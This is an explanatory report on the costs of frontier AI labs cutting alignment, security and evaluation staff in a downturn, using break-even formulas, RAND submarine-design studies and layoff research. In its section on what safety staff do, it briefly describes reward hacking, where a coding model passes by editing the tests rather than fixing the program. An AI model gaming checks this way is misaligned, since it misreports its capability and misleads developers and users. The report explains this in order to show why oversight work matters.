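# Cutting AI safety staff in a downturn: what experience with layoffs predicts

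## AI safety staff, and what it means to cut them

AI safety staff are the people at an AI developer who work on alignment, security or evaluation. Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Security means keeping unauthorised people from accessing the model or the machines it runs on. Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The most relevant employers are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

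Employers in many industries cut staff in a downturn because wages are one of the few large costs they can stop within months. When orders pick up, some lack skilled people and must pay heavily to get them. Nobody knows yet whether the same would happen to a frontier lab that shrank its safety staff. Labs have dissolved and shrunk safety teams since 2023, but mostly while the labs themselves were growing, so a forecast for a downturn has to rely on what happened to other employers and on how closely they resemble a lab.

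### What safety staff do

Alignment work often starts with a flaw in training. Labs train coding models partly by reward. The model attempts a programming task, software tests the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. A model can pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, a kind of cheating researchers call reward hacking. An alignment researcher reads samples of the model's work, finds the cheating, writes a detector for it, changes the reward so that it no longer favours cheating, and then checks whether the habit has spread to tasks unrelated to code. If nobody does this, training keeps strengthening the cheating, and the lab ships a model whose test scores overstate how well it works.

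Alignment staff also help monitor models at work inside the lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company now tracks, including its ability to oversee and interrupt the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) running on its systems. The amount of work to monitor is growing. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an agent may delegate dozens of separate tasks to other agents.

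Security staff mainly protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's permission and remove its safeguards. Security engineers limit how many people and machines can read the weights, and they investigate unusual traffic. They also cap how fast data can leave the servers, so that copying a whole model would take long enough for someone to notice. Without this work, a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee could steal the model, and the lab might never find out. The lab also couldn't undo the theft later, whereas it could pay to retrain a model that behaved badly.

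Before a lab releases a model, its evaluation staff test what the model could do for someone who meant harm. To test hacking ability, they build a mock company network, switch off the model's safeguards, give it an attacker's tools and run the attack many times. They then compare the success rate with a limit the lab set in advance. Such limits usually come from the lab's frontier safety policy, which sets out how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one by 2025. The policies typically commit a lab to strengthening its safeguards or holding a model back once the model crosses a limit. If nobody runs the tests, the lab doesn't know whether a model has crossed the limit, and the commitment has no effect.

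Some of this work would be easy to hand over, since a new employee can rerun a hacking test from good notes. Other parts depend on judgement, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR's staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it. Someone who has spent two years with such evidence knows which measurements have proved misleading before. This unwritten know-how is called tacit knowledge, and a company loses it when the people who hold it leave.

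### Five ways to lose the capacity

A lab can end up with less safety work without dismissing anyone. The five kinds of cuts below differ in whether they save money and how easily the lab can reverse them.

| Form of loss | Does it save money? | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff: the lab dismisses safety staff to reduce headcount | Yes, once notice and severance pay run out | Only by recall (rehiring the same people) or by finding and training new ones |
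| Unreplaced resignation: people leave and the lab does not fill their posts | Yes, at once and without severance | As with a layoff, but the person chose to go and may not want to return |
| Transfer: safety staff move to product work | Not directly, though it may spare the lab a hire elsewhere | Yes, and quickly, while the person stays and the skill is fresh |
| Splitting: the lab breaks up a team and spreads its members among other teams | Little or nothing | In part: the people remain, but the lab must rebuild their shared projects and leadership |
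| Computing budget: the team keeps its people but gets fewer chips to run experiments on | Only if the lab can return the chips or earn money with them | The chips, within days; the missed experiments, never |

A lab can reduce its payroll through layoffs or through a hiring freeze, in which it doesn't replace people who resign. In a layoff the lab chooses who goes, so a careful manager can keep the one person who understands the monitoring system. In a freeze the lab doesn't choose, and the people with the best outside offers tend to leave first. The lab may therefore lose more skill for each salary saved under a freeze, even though a freeze looks gentler.

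Transfers are the hardest to see from outside, because total headcount stays the same and the line between safety and product work is blurred. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, had the same problem defining which uses of a lab's computing power make models more capable, so that those uses could be limited. They concluded that no classification could be exact, and chose to err towards counting work as capabilities work, partly because companies might relabel their activities to escape a limit. Any figure for the size of a safety team should be treated with similar caution. An engineer who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more reliably is doing both safety and product work, and a lab can count that engineer whichever way suits it.

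Splitting a safety team among product teams can be reasonable, because a researcher who sits with the people building a product hears of problems earlier and can get fixes into the code. But that researcher then answers to a manager with a release date, and long-range projects that no product needs this year lose their backing within the company. Whether a particular split reduced the safety work or just moved it depends on what the members did afterwards, which outsiders seldom learn.

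The computing budget matters because much alignment and evaluation research consists of experiments on large models, which researchers cannot run without chips. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Moving all of that to the rest of the research programme would increase the programme's computing power by only about 6%.

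Cutting safety research could do more for sales, because it would free computing power to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative split of a lab's computing power: 64% to making models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safety research and 4% to the classifiers that screen for misuse. On those figures, moving the safety research share to customers would raise the capacity for paying work by about a fifth. That helps a lab with more customers than it can serve. In a downturn caused by weak demand, the extra capacity would earn little, and a lab that rents its chips on long contracts would have to pay for them anyway.

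### The claim to be tested

The usual warning about cutting specialists in a bad year bundles together three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. The cut saves money quickly.
2. The skill is missing when work returns.
3. Rebuilding the capacity costs more than keeping it would have.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. The first fails if severance pay uses up the first year's savings. The second fails if former staff are willing to come back, or if those who stayed can cover for them. The third depends heavily on how long the downturn lasts. The cost of keeping a team grows every month, whereas the replacement cost comes once. Replacement cost is everything the lab spends to refill a post, including search, signing payments, any rise in pay, and output lost while the new person learns. A long enough downturn can make dismissal cheaper even when rehiring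 is very expensive.

The second claim may not apply to safety staff in the same way. When an aircraft maker loses orders, it has fewer aircraft to build, and the work returns when the orders do. A safety team's workload depends on the number and power of the models the lab trains and runs, which need not fall with revenue. A lab short of money might well rush out a stronger model to win customers back. It could then need the lost skills during the downturn, before any recovery.

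The third claim covers only the lab's own finances. If a reduced security team misses a theft, or a dangerous model is released untested, much of the harm falls on people outside the lab and doesn't show up in its accounts. A cut could therefore benefit the lab financially and still leave everyone else worse off.

### What a downturn would look like for a lab

For a frontier lab, a downturn is a period when revenue or funding falls, or grows too slowly to cover costs, so that the lab must cut spending. The definition includes the need to cut spending because frontier labs can lose a great deal of money for years while investors cover the losses.

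OpenAI is closer to financial trouble than the other large independent lab. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock pay, which was $2.6 billion according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including stock pay, the operating loss was $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

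OpenAI's growth then appeared to stop. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it sought. A month earlier, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) had described the company as regaining momentum through new models and steep price cuts.

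If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays flat at $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, its fourth-quarter revenue will still be about 25% higher than its third, provided the figure is accurate. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at that rate without raising more money.

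Anthropic is in a stronger position. Dina gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to about 47%, which is still very fast for almost any business. Anthropic's revenue is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held $131 billion in October. Its stock market listing in November raised another $81 billion.

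Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in a downturn in December 2026. OpenAI meets part of the definition because its revenue does not cover its costs, but it has enough cash to continue and nothing yet forces it to make cuts. Google and Meta fund their labs from large advertising businesses, and a downturn at those labs would probably be a decision by the parent company to spend less on AI.

If a downturn did come to an independent lab, sales would probably stall and investors would hold back while the bills for computing power kept arriving. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure. To the extent that such contracts are binding, a lab would have to save elsewhere, and it would be slow to cut the research that makes its models more capable. As Mowshowitz reads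 the share prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Safety staff are therefore more exposed to cuts than their cost would suggest.

Safety staff cost little compared with a frontier lab's losses. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $23.5 billion in the third quarter, and it would have had to cut those costs by more than half to break even on that quarter's sales. Stock pay for the entire workforce made up about 11% of the total and used no cash. Dismissing safety staff, who are a fraction of that workforce, would save a lab short of cash little beyond their cash salaries. The first of the three claims therefore looks weaker for a frontier lab than for an employer whose main expense is wages. A lab might still cut safety staff as part of an even reduction across all teams, or to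 show investors that it is serious about costs.

A lab's chances of rehiring its safety staff would also depend on whether it alone was in trouble or the whole industry was. On the day the news of OpenAI's plateau spread, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, though a Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also hurt Nvidia. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. In an industry-wide slump, dismissed specialists would have few places to go, and a lab could hope to rehire many of them later. If OpenAI alone had to cut while Anthropic kept growing, its former safety staff could easily find jobs at a competitor, and OpenAI would have to outbid their new employer to get them back.

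## When dismissing specialists costs more than keeping them

The break-even length is how long a downturn must last before dismissing staff and later rehiring costs less than keeping them.

### The break-even length

Suppose an employer will not need a post during a downturn but will need it again afterwards. If it keeps the employee, it pays the full cost of employment (salary, benefits and payroll taxes) until the downturn ends. If it dismisses the employee, it pays severance, then the replacement cost, and it also bears any harm that results from nobody doing the job in between. The two choices cost the same when:

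break-even length in years = (severance + replacement cost + expected harm during the gap) ÷ yearly employment cost

This example uses assumed figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. An employee in an ordinary office job costs $100,000 a year. Severance is $15,000, hiring a successor costs $10,000, and the successor's slow first months cost another $10,000 in lost output. Nothing goes wrong while the post is empty, so expected harm is zero. Dismissing and replacing the employee therefore costs $35,000, which is 0.35 of a year's cost, or about four months. Dismissal is cheaper if the employer expects the downturn to last longer than that.

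The break-even length depends on the ratio of these costs to pay, not on the level of pay. If an AI specialist earns ten times as much as the office worker, and severance and replacement cost are also ten times as high, the break-even length is still four months. It is longer for specialists only if replacing them costs more relative to their pay. If replacing the $100,000 employee cost $100,000, the break-even length would be nearly 14 months.

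### Recall, discounting and the value of waiting

Dismissal costs less if the employer can later rehire the same people. If half of the dismissed employees came back and needed no search or training, the expected replacement cost in the ordinary case would fall from $20,000 to $10,000, and the break-even length would fall to three months. The chance of rehiring them shrinks as the downturn goes on, because they take other jobs.

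Timing also slightly favours dismissal. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a firm pays for a layoff at once but pays for rehiring only when it refills the post, and money due later counts for less today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $20,000 bill due in a year is equivalent to about $18,200 now. Discounting makes almost no difference to a break-even length of four months, partly because the saved salaries also arrive over time. It matters more when replacement is expensive and far off.

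Uncertainty about the length of the downturn, however, is a reason to wait before dismissing anyone. Suppose the downturn is equally likely to end after one month or after a year, and the employer will know which at the end of the first month. The average length is six and a half months, which under the formula is long enough to justify dismissing the office worker now, at a cost of $35,000. But the employer could keep the worker for one month, at about $8,300, and dismiss only if the downturn continues. It would then have a 50% chance of avoiding the $35,000, so its expected cost would be about $25,800.

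In this simple set-up, delaying a dismissal saves money if the delay is shorter than the break-even length multiplied by the chance that the downturn ends during the delay. If that chance is 50%, the limit is about two months for the office worker and about seven for the employee who costs $100,000 to replace.

Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option. According to *Reactivation of idled resources in uncertain environments*, waiting is valuable when the future is uncertain, the decision can be delayed, and reversing it later would waste money. A lab with nearly three years of cash, like OpenAI, can delay the decision, but one with three months of cash cannot.

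The same reasoning makes firms slow to rehire. When demand picks up, a firm can't be sure the recovery will last, so it puts off paying to restart, as the paper found among Texas drilling companies with idle rigs. Hiring costs can add to the delay. *The optimality of an (s, S) hiring policy* (2026) shows that an employer with a fixed cost for each round of recruitment does best to let its workforce shrink to a lower limit and then hire back up to a target in one go. A skill shortage can therefore last well beyond the downturn that caused it.

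### American submarine designers

The US Navy faced this choice in the 2000s. Design work on its Virginia-class submarines was ending, and for the first time since the arrival of nuclear power, no new submarine design was about to follow. The Navy asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, what to do with the designers in the meantime. RAND published its answer in 2007 as *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities*.

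RAND compared two strategies at each of the two shipyards able to design a nuclear submarine, Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman Newport News. Under "do nothing", the yard would cut designers as work ran out and rebuild the workforce for the next submarine. Under "do something", it would stop cutting at a chosen number of designers and keep paying them until the next submarine, even without enough work for all of them.

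A computer model then simulated the workforce in three-month steps, with staff hired or dismissed at each step to match the work due. New recruits were less productive, and experienced designers lost time teaching them. Unfinished work piled up and delayed the design. RAND assumed that each 1% of delay added 1% to the cost, which is close to what happened on the Ohio and Virginia submarines. On the Seawolf, costs had grown about twice as fast as the schedule.

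In the main scenario, design work on a new missile submarine starts in 2014, lasts 15 years and takes about 35 million hours. Costs are in 2006 dollars.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next submarine under "do nothing" | about 3 years | about 7 years |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | about 800 | about 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
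| Cost of the next design under "do nothing" | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Cost of the gap and the next design with the core kept | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Saving from keeping the core | 10% | 36% |

These figures imply that spending $600 million during the gap at Electric Boat would cut the cost of the later design by about $1 billion, and that spending $900 million at Newport News would save about $3 billion. Newport News had more to lose because its work on a new aircraft carrier would end around 2015, leaving fewer designers to rebuild from. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) includes the people needed for the remaining work in its core numbers. Keeping more than about 1,400 people at Electric Boat would have cost more than doing nothing.

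In the simple formula, a longer gap always favours dismissal, but in RAND's model it favoured keeping the core. Moving the start of the design from 2014 to 2018 added $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion to the cost of "do nothing" at Electric Boat, depending on the size of the project, but only $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion to the cost of keeping a core. The replacement cost rose because the longer the yard waited, the fewer experienced people it had left to train newcomers.

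An employer that adds up the replacement cost of each post separately will underestimate the cost of losing a whole team. Colleagues can teach one engineer's successor, but when most of a team leaves, the first recruits have almost nobody to learn from. The employer can avoid much of that cost by keeping a small core with the right skills. RAND wanted every skill group represented, and it noted that about a tenth of the technical skills took ten years of experience on the job to develop.

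The Navy also had its own designers, who checked the safety and performance of the shipyards' work and designed some components. They are the study's closest counterpart to a lab's safety staff. Many worked at the Carderock Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, which charged their time to particular programmes. With no submarine to design, they would move to other funded work or leave. RAND estimated that keeping a core of them on relevant work, along with their facilities, would cost an extra $30 million to $35 million a year.

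RAND preferred to remove most of the gap. If the Navy started the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, the designers would have real work almost throughout. The total cost would fall to about $2.9 billion at either yard, 17% less than the cheapest 15-year plan at Electric Boat and 22% less than the cheapest at Newport News. The drawbacks were five more years of overheads, more time for the Navy to change what it wanted, and a risk that the design would be out of date when the first boat went to sea. RAND recommended that the Navy seriously consider the early start, and fund a core of designers if it judged the early start too risky.

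These are forecasts from a model, and the two shipyards supplied the data on hiring, training and productivity. Both yards stood to gain if the Navy paid for designers they would otherwise dismiss, although RAND compared their figures with other shipyards'. Some of the model's other assumptions made "do nothing" look too cheap. RAND assumed that a yard could always find skilled recruits, however far its workforce had shrunk, and that designers would not leave an industry with an uncertain future. It also left out the cost of rebuilding parts of a submarine after a design error. Discounting changed the results little. More pessimistic assumptions about productivity, resignations and hiring raised the best size for Electric Boat's core workforce from 800 to 1,000, and more optimistic ones lowered it to 650.

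The comparison with a frontier lab is weaker on hiring. Some submarine skills, such as making a hull quiet or resistant to shock, may not exist outside the industry, so a yard that loses them has to train people for years. A lab can recruit from rivals, universities and nonprofit evaluators, so it would probably spend more on pay to attract experienced people and less on training.

### Britain's Astute submarines

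Something like RAND's "do nothing" had already happened in Britain. RAND's *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011) reports that Britain began designing its Astute attack submarines almost 20 years after it had designed the previous class. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers had also retired or changed careers.

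By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late and the programme was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its contract price. The delay falls between the three and seven years that RAND's model predicted for the American yards, but it had too many other causes to confirm the model.

RAND lists eight reasons why the design went wrong after the contract was signed in 1997. Three directly concern the loss of people: skilled staff were retiring, the project's leaders kept changing because of departures and takeovers, and both the government and the contractor underestimated the effect of the long gap. The others include design software that was much harder to use than expected and a hands-off policy that kept the government from seeing the contractor's problems. RAND calls the gap "a big contributor" but doesn't estimate how much of the delay or the overrun it caused.

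Part of the overrun also came from setting the price too low at the start. The government had pushed the contractor several hundred million pounds below its first bid, and the reserve for unexpected problems had shrunk from £451 million to £133 million. Inflation then ran higher than the contract assumed. The loss of skills clearly did serious damage, but the £1.35 billion does not measure that damage alone.

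The government's cuts to its own staff are a closer parallel to AI safety teams. During the previous programme, about 50 officials had worked at the shipyard to check the design and construction. For Astute, the Ministry of Defence reduced them to four because it wanted a smaller government and expected industry to manage the risks. The contractor also had no system for tracking progress. The problems surfaced only in August 2002, when the project was already more than three years late. The ministry later put more than 30 people back. A lab that cut its evaluation staff could likewise lose the people who would notice the damage.

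Britain recovered partly with help from abroad. In 2003, about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat began helping with the Astute submarines, most of them working from the United States over a secure data link. One later became the project's director. This worked because an American company still employed people with the skills Britain had lost. If only one lab were in trouble, it could similarly turn to outside experts, but fewer would be available if every lab cut staff at once.

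After Astute's problems, RAND still thought a country could accept some gaps, but advised it to understand their effects and allow for them in budgets and schedules. For Britain's next gap, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) recommended keeping a core of designers, with a minimum of about 200 people. A few were enough in some specialties, but marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each.

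### Work that continues through the downturn

Submarine designers had less to do in the gap between designs, so their absence did little harm until the next design began. Safety work doesn't necessarily shrink when a lab's revenue falls, so the lab could be short of safety staff from the day they leave.

The formula can allow for this. Suppose the empty post causes a steady amount of harm each year. Dismissal then saves only the difference between the yearly employment cost and the yearly harm:

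break-even length in years = (severance + replacement cost) ÷ (yearly employment cost − yearly harm)

In the ordinary case, harm of $60,000 a year would raise the break-even length from about four months to ten and a half. At $100,000 a year, the dismissal would never break even, because the employer would lose at least as much from the missing work as it saved in pay.

This probably applies more to some safety jobs than to others. A lab has to guard its model weights for as long as they are worth stealing, whatever its revenue, so security work should hardly shrink. Evaluation work comes in bursts around new models. If a lab short of money trained fewer models, its evaluators would have less to do and would be more like the submarine designers, but they would have more to do if the lab rushed out new models instead. Some alignment research can wait a year without immediate harm, but monitoring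 the agents already at work inside the lab cannot. These predictions are based on what the jobs involve and have not yet been tested in a real downturn.

### Harm to people outside the lab

The Navy would have borne most of the consequences of losing its designers, since it would have received the late and expensive submarines. A lab would bear only part of the harm from missing safety work. If a thief used stolen model weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality.

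A small chance of a very large loss can change whether dismissal pays. Suppose, again for illustration, that leaving a security post empty adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the lab would bear a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. With the other figures from the ordinary case, dismissal would pay for the lab after a little over five months, but it would never pay if everyone's losses were counted.

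Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, and a lab could reasonably argue that a particular post prevents very little. But a lab that counts only its own losses will tend to cut too many safety staff, even if it calculates its own costs perfectly. The size of this error is less clear. Legal liability would reduce it by making the lab pay for more of the damage, but a bankrupt lab could not pay. Outside funders could also pay for a core of safety staff, much as RAND proposed that the Navy pay for designers the shipyards did not need at the time.

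### When the money runs out

All these calculations assume that the employer survives the downturn. If a company keeps every specialist and then goes bankrupt, the specialists lose their jobs along with everyone else. Some of them will take their skills to other employers, but what they knew about the company's own systems may be of little use there.

A company with $10 million in cash that loses $1 million a month has ten months to find new money. Cutting its monthly losses by a fifth would give it twelve and a half months, enough time to be saved by an investment that arrives in the twelfth. The cut could then be right even if rehiring later cost several times what it saved, because the company would otherwise have run out of money before the investment arrived.

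This argument is strongest for a small developer whose main expense is wages. It is much weaker for a frontier lab, where safety staff account for very little of the spending. Severance also uses up cash at the start, and in the ordinary case it takes nearly two months of saved pay to recover the $15,000 paid out. A company weeks from running out of money could therefore make its position worse by dismissing people, unless it can delay or avoid the severance.

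### Shorter hours and temporary reassignment

An employer can often cut payroll without dismissing anyone. If ten employees each work one day less a week for a fifth less pay, the employer saves as much in wages as it would by dismissing two of them. It pays no severance or replacement costs, and it keeps all ten people's tacit knowledge. However, it still pays for most of their benefits and office space, and the employees with the best outside offers may leave.

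Many European governments encourage this through short-time work schemes, which replace part of the pay that employees lose. In Germany, which has the best-known scheme, output fell by about 5% in 2009 and around 1.5 million people were on short time at the peak, yet unemployment hardly rose. It also helped that many German employers let staff use up overtime they had banked in better years, and that some had struggled to find skilled workers before the recession and were reluctant to lose them. Such schemes can waste public money on jobs that employers would have kept anyway or that never become viable again.

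The German example supports shorter hours for skilled staff whose work has temporarily run out. If safety staff still have a full workload, shorter hours would leave a fifth of it undone, although that is easier to manage than losing one person's knowledge completely. Public money would also help a frontier lab less. The work-sharing scheme in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, pays a share of ordinary unemployment benefit, which is tiny compared with an AI specialist's salary.

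Temporary reassignment keeps people on full pay, so it saves money only if their other work is worth paying for, and their specialist skills fade in the meantime. Both American shipyards told RAND that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency at designing new ones. The shipyard at Barrow had filled the gap by designing and building surface ships. This kept part of the workforce employed, but the ships were much simpler than submarines, and designers needed for the Astute submarine were still working on them when that contract arrived. A lab that moved alignment researchers to product work could face both problems. It would be more likely to get them back still in practice if it set a return date within a year and left them some time for their old work.

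## What statistical studies find about firms that cut staff

RAND's figures for the submarine yards were forecasts, but researchers have also tracked profits, share prices and resignations at firms that actually cut staff. Most of these firms were large public companies, and much of the data predates the frontier labs.

### Profits after a cut

Steel and House (2024), in *Short-term pain for long-term gain*, pooled 905 results from 114 sources to measure how layoffs relate to financial performance. They counted only layoffs, not resignations or dismissals for misconduct, and excluded studies that relied on managers' own impressions of how the firm had done.

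Each result is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 usually written as r. If r is zero, knowing that a firm cut staff doesn't help predict its profits. A negative r means that firms that cut staff tended to do worse. If half of all firms cut staff and r is −0.10, 45% of the firms that cut would have above-median profits, against 55% of the others.

The table gives the results for accounting performance, which covers measures such as profit margin and return on assets. The first row compares firms that cut staff with firms that didn't, and the second compares firms' results after the cuts with their own earlier results. The ranges show where the true average could plausibly lie.

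| Comparison | One to two years after the cut | Two years or more after |
|---|---|---|
| With other firms | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.03) | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.01) |
| With the same firms earlier | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.04) |

In the second year after a cut, firms that had cut staff were slightly less profitable than firms that hadn't (−0.10). The later gap (−0.07) was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could explain it. This is weak evidence of a recovery, because the two estimates are close and their ranges overlap almost completely. Compared with their own past, the firms that cut staff showed no clear change in profitability at first and a small decline later. Both rows can be right, since they come from different samples and the profits of firms that kept their staff may have fallen too.

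All four effects are small. A correlation of −0.10 means that whether a firm cut staff accounts for about 1% of the variation in profitability. Results also vary a good deal between studies. Steel and House tested possible explanations for this, including the firm's size, location and ownership, and how researchers had measured the cut. None of these made a substantial difference, so a manager can't use the results to tell which kinds of firm gain or lose from a layoff.

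The averages are evidence against layoffs usually making a firm more profitable in the long run, but they are much weaker evidence that layoffs do serious damage. An average near zero could mean that layoffs had little effect at most firms, or that large gains at some firms offset large losses at others.

Profit is also a poor measure of the harm from cutting a lab's safety staff, because much of that harm would fall on outsiders or appear only years later.

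### Troubled firms cut more

The management professor Wayne Cascio told CU Denver Business School (2020) that companies doing well tend to grow their workforce and those doing badly tend to shrink it. This creates what statisticians call a selection problem, because a firm already in trouble will probably have poor results next year too, whether or not it dismisses anyone.

Comparing the average returns of firms that cut staff with those of firms that didn't can mislead, because troubled firms may be more likely to cut. Suppose 100 troubled firms earn 2% a year on their assets and 100 healthy firms earn 8%. Forty of the troubled firms and ten of the healthy ones cut staff, and the cuts have no effect on profits. The 50 firms that cut then earn 3.2% on average, and the other 150 earn 5.6%, which makes it look as if layoffs lower a firm's return by 2.4 percentage points. Even if every cut had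 raised a firm's return by one point, the firms that cut would still average 1.4 points less than the others.

The real data shows signs of this. Steel and House found that firms that cut staff were already less profitable than others two or more years beforehand, with a correlation of −0.16, although the range around that figure is wide (−0.30 to −0.02). The correlation afterwards was −0.10. Taken at face value, the firms that cut were behind before the layoff and slightly less behind after it. The layoff could have helped them a little, or they could have recovered without it.

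The link between poor performance and later layoffs has varied over time. In studies of the 1980s, when managers saw layoffs as a sign of serious trouble, firms that cut staff had done much worse than others beforehand (−0.32). In the 1990s the link disappeared, as layoffs became an accepted way for healthy firms to raise profits. In the 2000s firms again tended to cut staff after their own results had declined.

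Selection can also hide damage from layoffs. Firms often cut staff after an unusually bad year, which is usually due in part to bad luck that would have passed anyway. The rebound can then mask harm from the cuts. Firms that go bankrupt also drop out of the data, because they have no later profits to report. A few studies have found that bankruptcy is more likely after layoffs, so the averages for surviving firms may look too good. But the trouble that led to the layoffs may also have caused the bankruptcies.

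Steel and House acknowledge that nobody can observe how a firm that cut staff would have done without the cut. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing firms that had similar results before the cut, but managers often know about a lost customer or a failing product before it shows up in the accounts.

Share prices avoid part of the problem because they move within hours of an announcement, and the price beforehand already reflects whatever investors knew. *Stock investors' reaction to layoff announcements* (Eshghi and Astvansh, 2023) combined 78 studies covering 34,594 announcements and found that share prices fell by about 0.55% on average, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Prices fell when the layoff was a response to problems such as falling demand, but investors did not react on average when the firm presented it as a way to become more efficient.

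The difference suggests that much of the fall is a response to bad news about the business. When a layoff follows a drop in orders, investors learn from it that the drop is serious. The price would probably have fallen in the same way if the company had published its order book instead.

Steel and House found a similar split, except that firms not in decline saw a small rise in their share price. In both cases the effect disappeared within days. Eshghi and Astvansh found that investors had become more lenient over the years, whereas Steel and House found that reactions in the 2000s were about as negative as in the 1980s. Either way, a lab that cut staff to reassure investors after its sales had stalled could not count on a higher share price.

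Selection would work differently at a lab that cut safety staff while it was growing. Poor results would not be the reason for the cut, but the lab's managers might care less about safety than managers elsewhere. A later safety failure could result from the loss of staff, the managers' attitude, or both.

### Resignations after a layoff

Layoffs can also prompt resignations among people the employer wanted to keep. *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) tested whether companies that laid people off had more resignations afterwards. According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, the study used two years of data from companies that had applied for *Fortune* magazine's list of the best companies to work for. *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008) puts the number of companies at about 200.

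At companies with no layoffs, 10.4% of employees left in a year, compared with 13% at companies that laid off 0.5% of their staff. The difference, 2.6% of the workforce, is more than five times the share laid off, and this ratio became the study's best-known result.

The ratio is much lower for larger layoffs. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Don't hit that downsize button … yet* puts turnover after a 10% layoff at 15.5%. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* gives another widely quoted figure, that a 1% layoff raises voluntary turnover by 31%. This is a relative increase, so turnover rises from the 10.4% base to about 13.6%, not 41%.

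| Share of staff laid off | Share who then leave by choice in a year | Extra departures per person laid off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | |
| 0.5% | 13.0% | about 5 |
| 1% | about 13.6% | about 3 |
| 10% | 15.5% | about 0.5 |

A layoff 20 times as large is therefore associated with only about twice as many extra resignations. One explanation is that any layoff makes employees doubt that their jobs are secure, and its size matters less. Selection could produce the same pattern if companies that dismiss even a few people are usually worse places to work, or have worse prospects, and more of their staff would resign anyway.

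Trevor and Nyberg tried to support the causal explanation by also measuring commitment, meaning how attached employees felt to their employer. Companies that had laid people off had less committed staff, and companies with less committed staff had more resignations. This fits the explanation that layoffs drive people away by weakening their loyalty, but selection could also explain it, because a company with poor prospects could lose its employees' loyalty before it laid anyone off.

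If the figures did apply to a lab, one that laid off four of its 40 safety staff would have 36 left. About four of them would leave in the following year at the normal turnover rate, and between five and six at the higher rate, so the lab would lose about two more people than it had planned. If it had to replace those two at once, the break-even length in the previous section's examples would rise from about four months to a little over five for the ordinary office job. For the job that costs a year's pay to refill, it would rise from nearly 14 months to almost 20.

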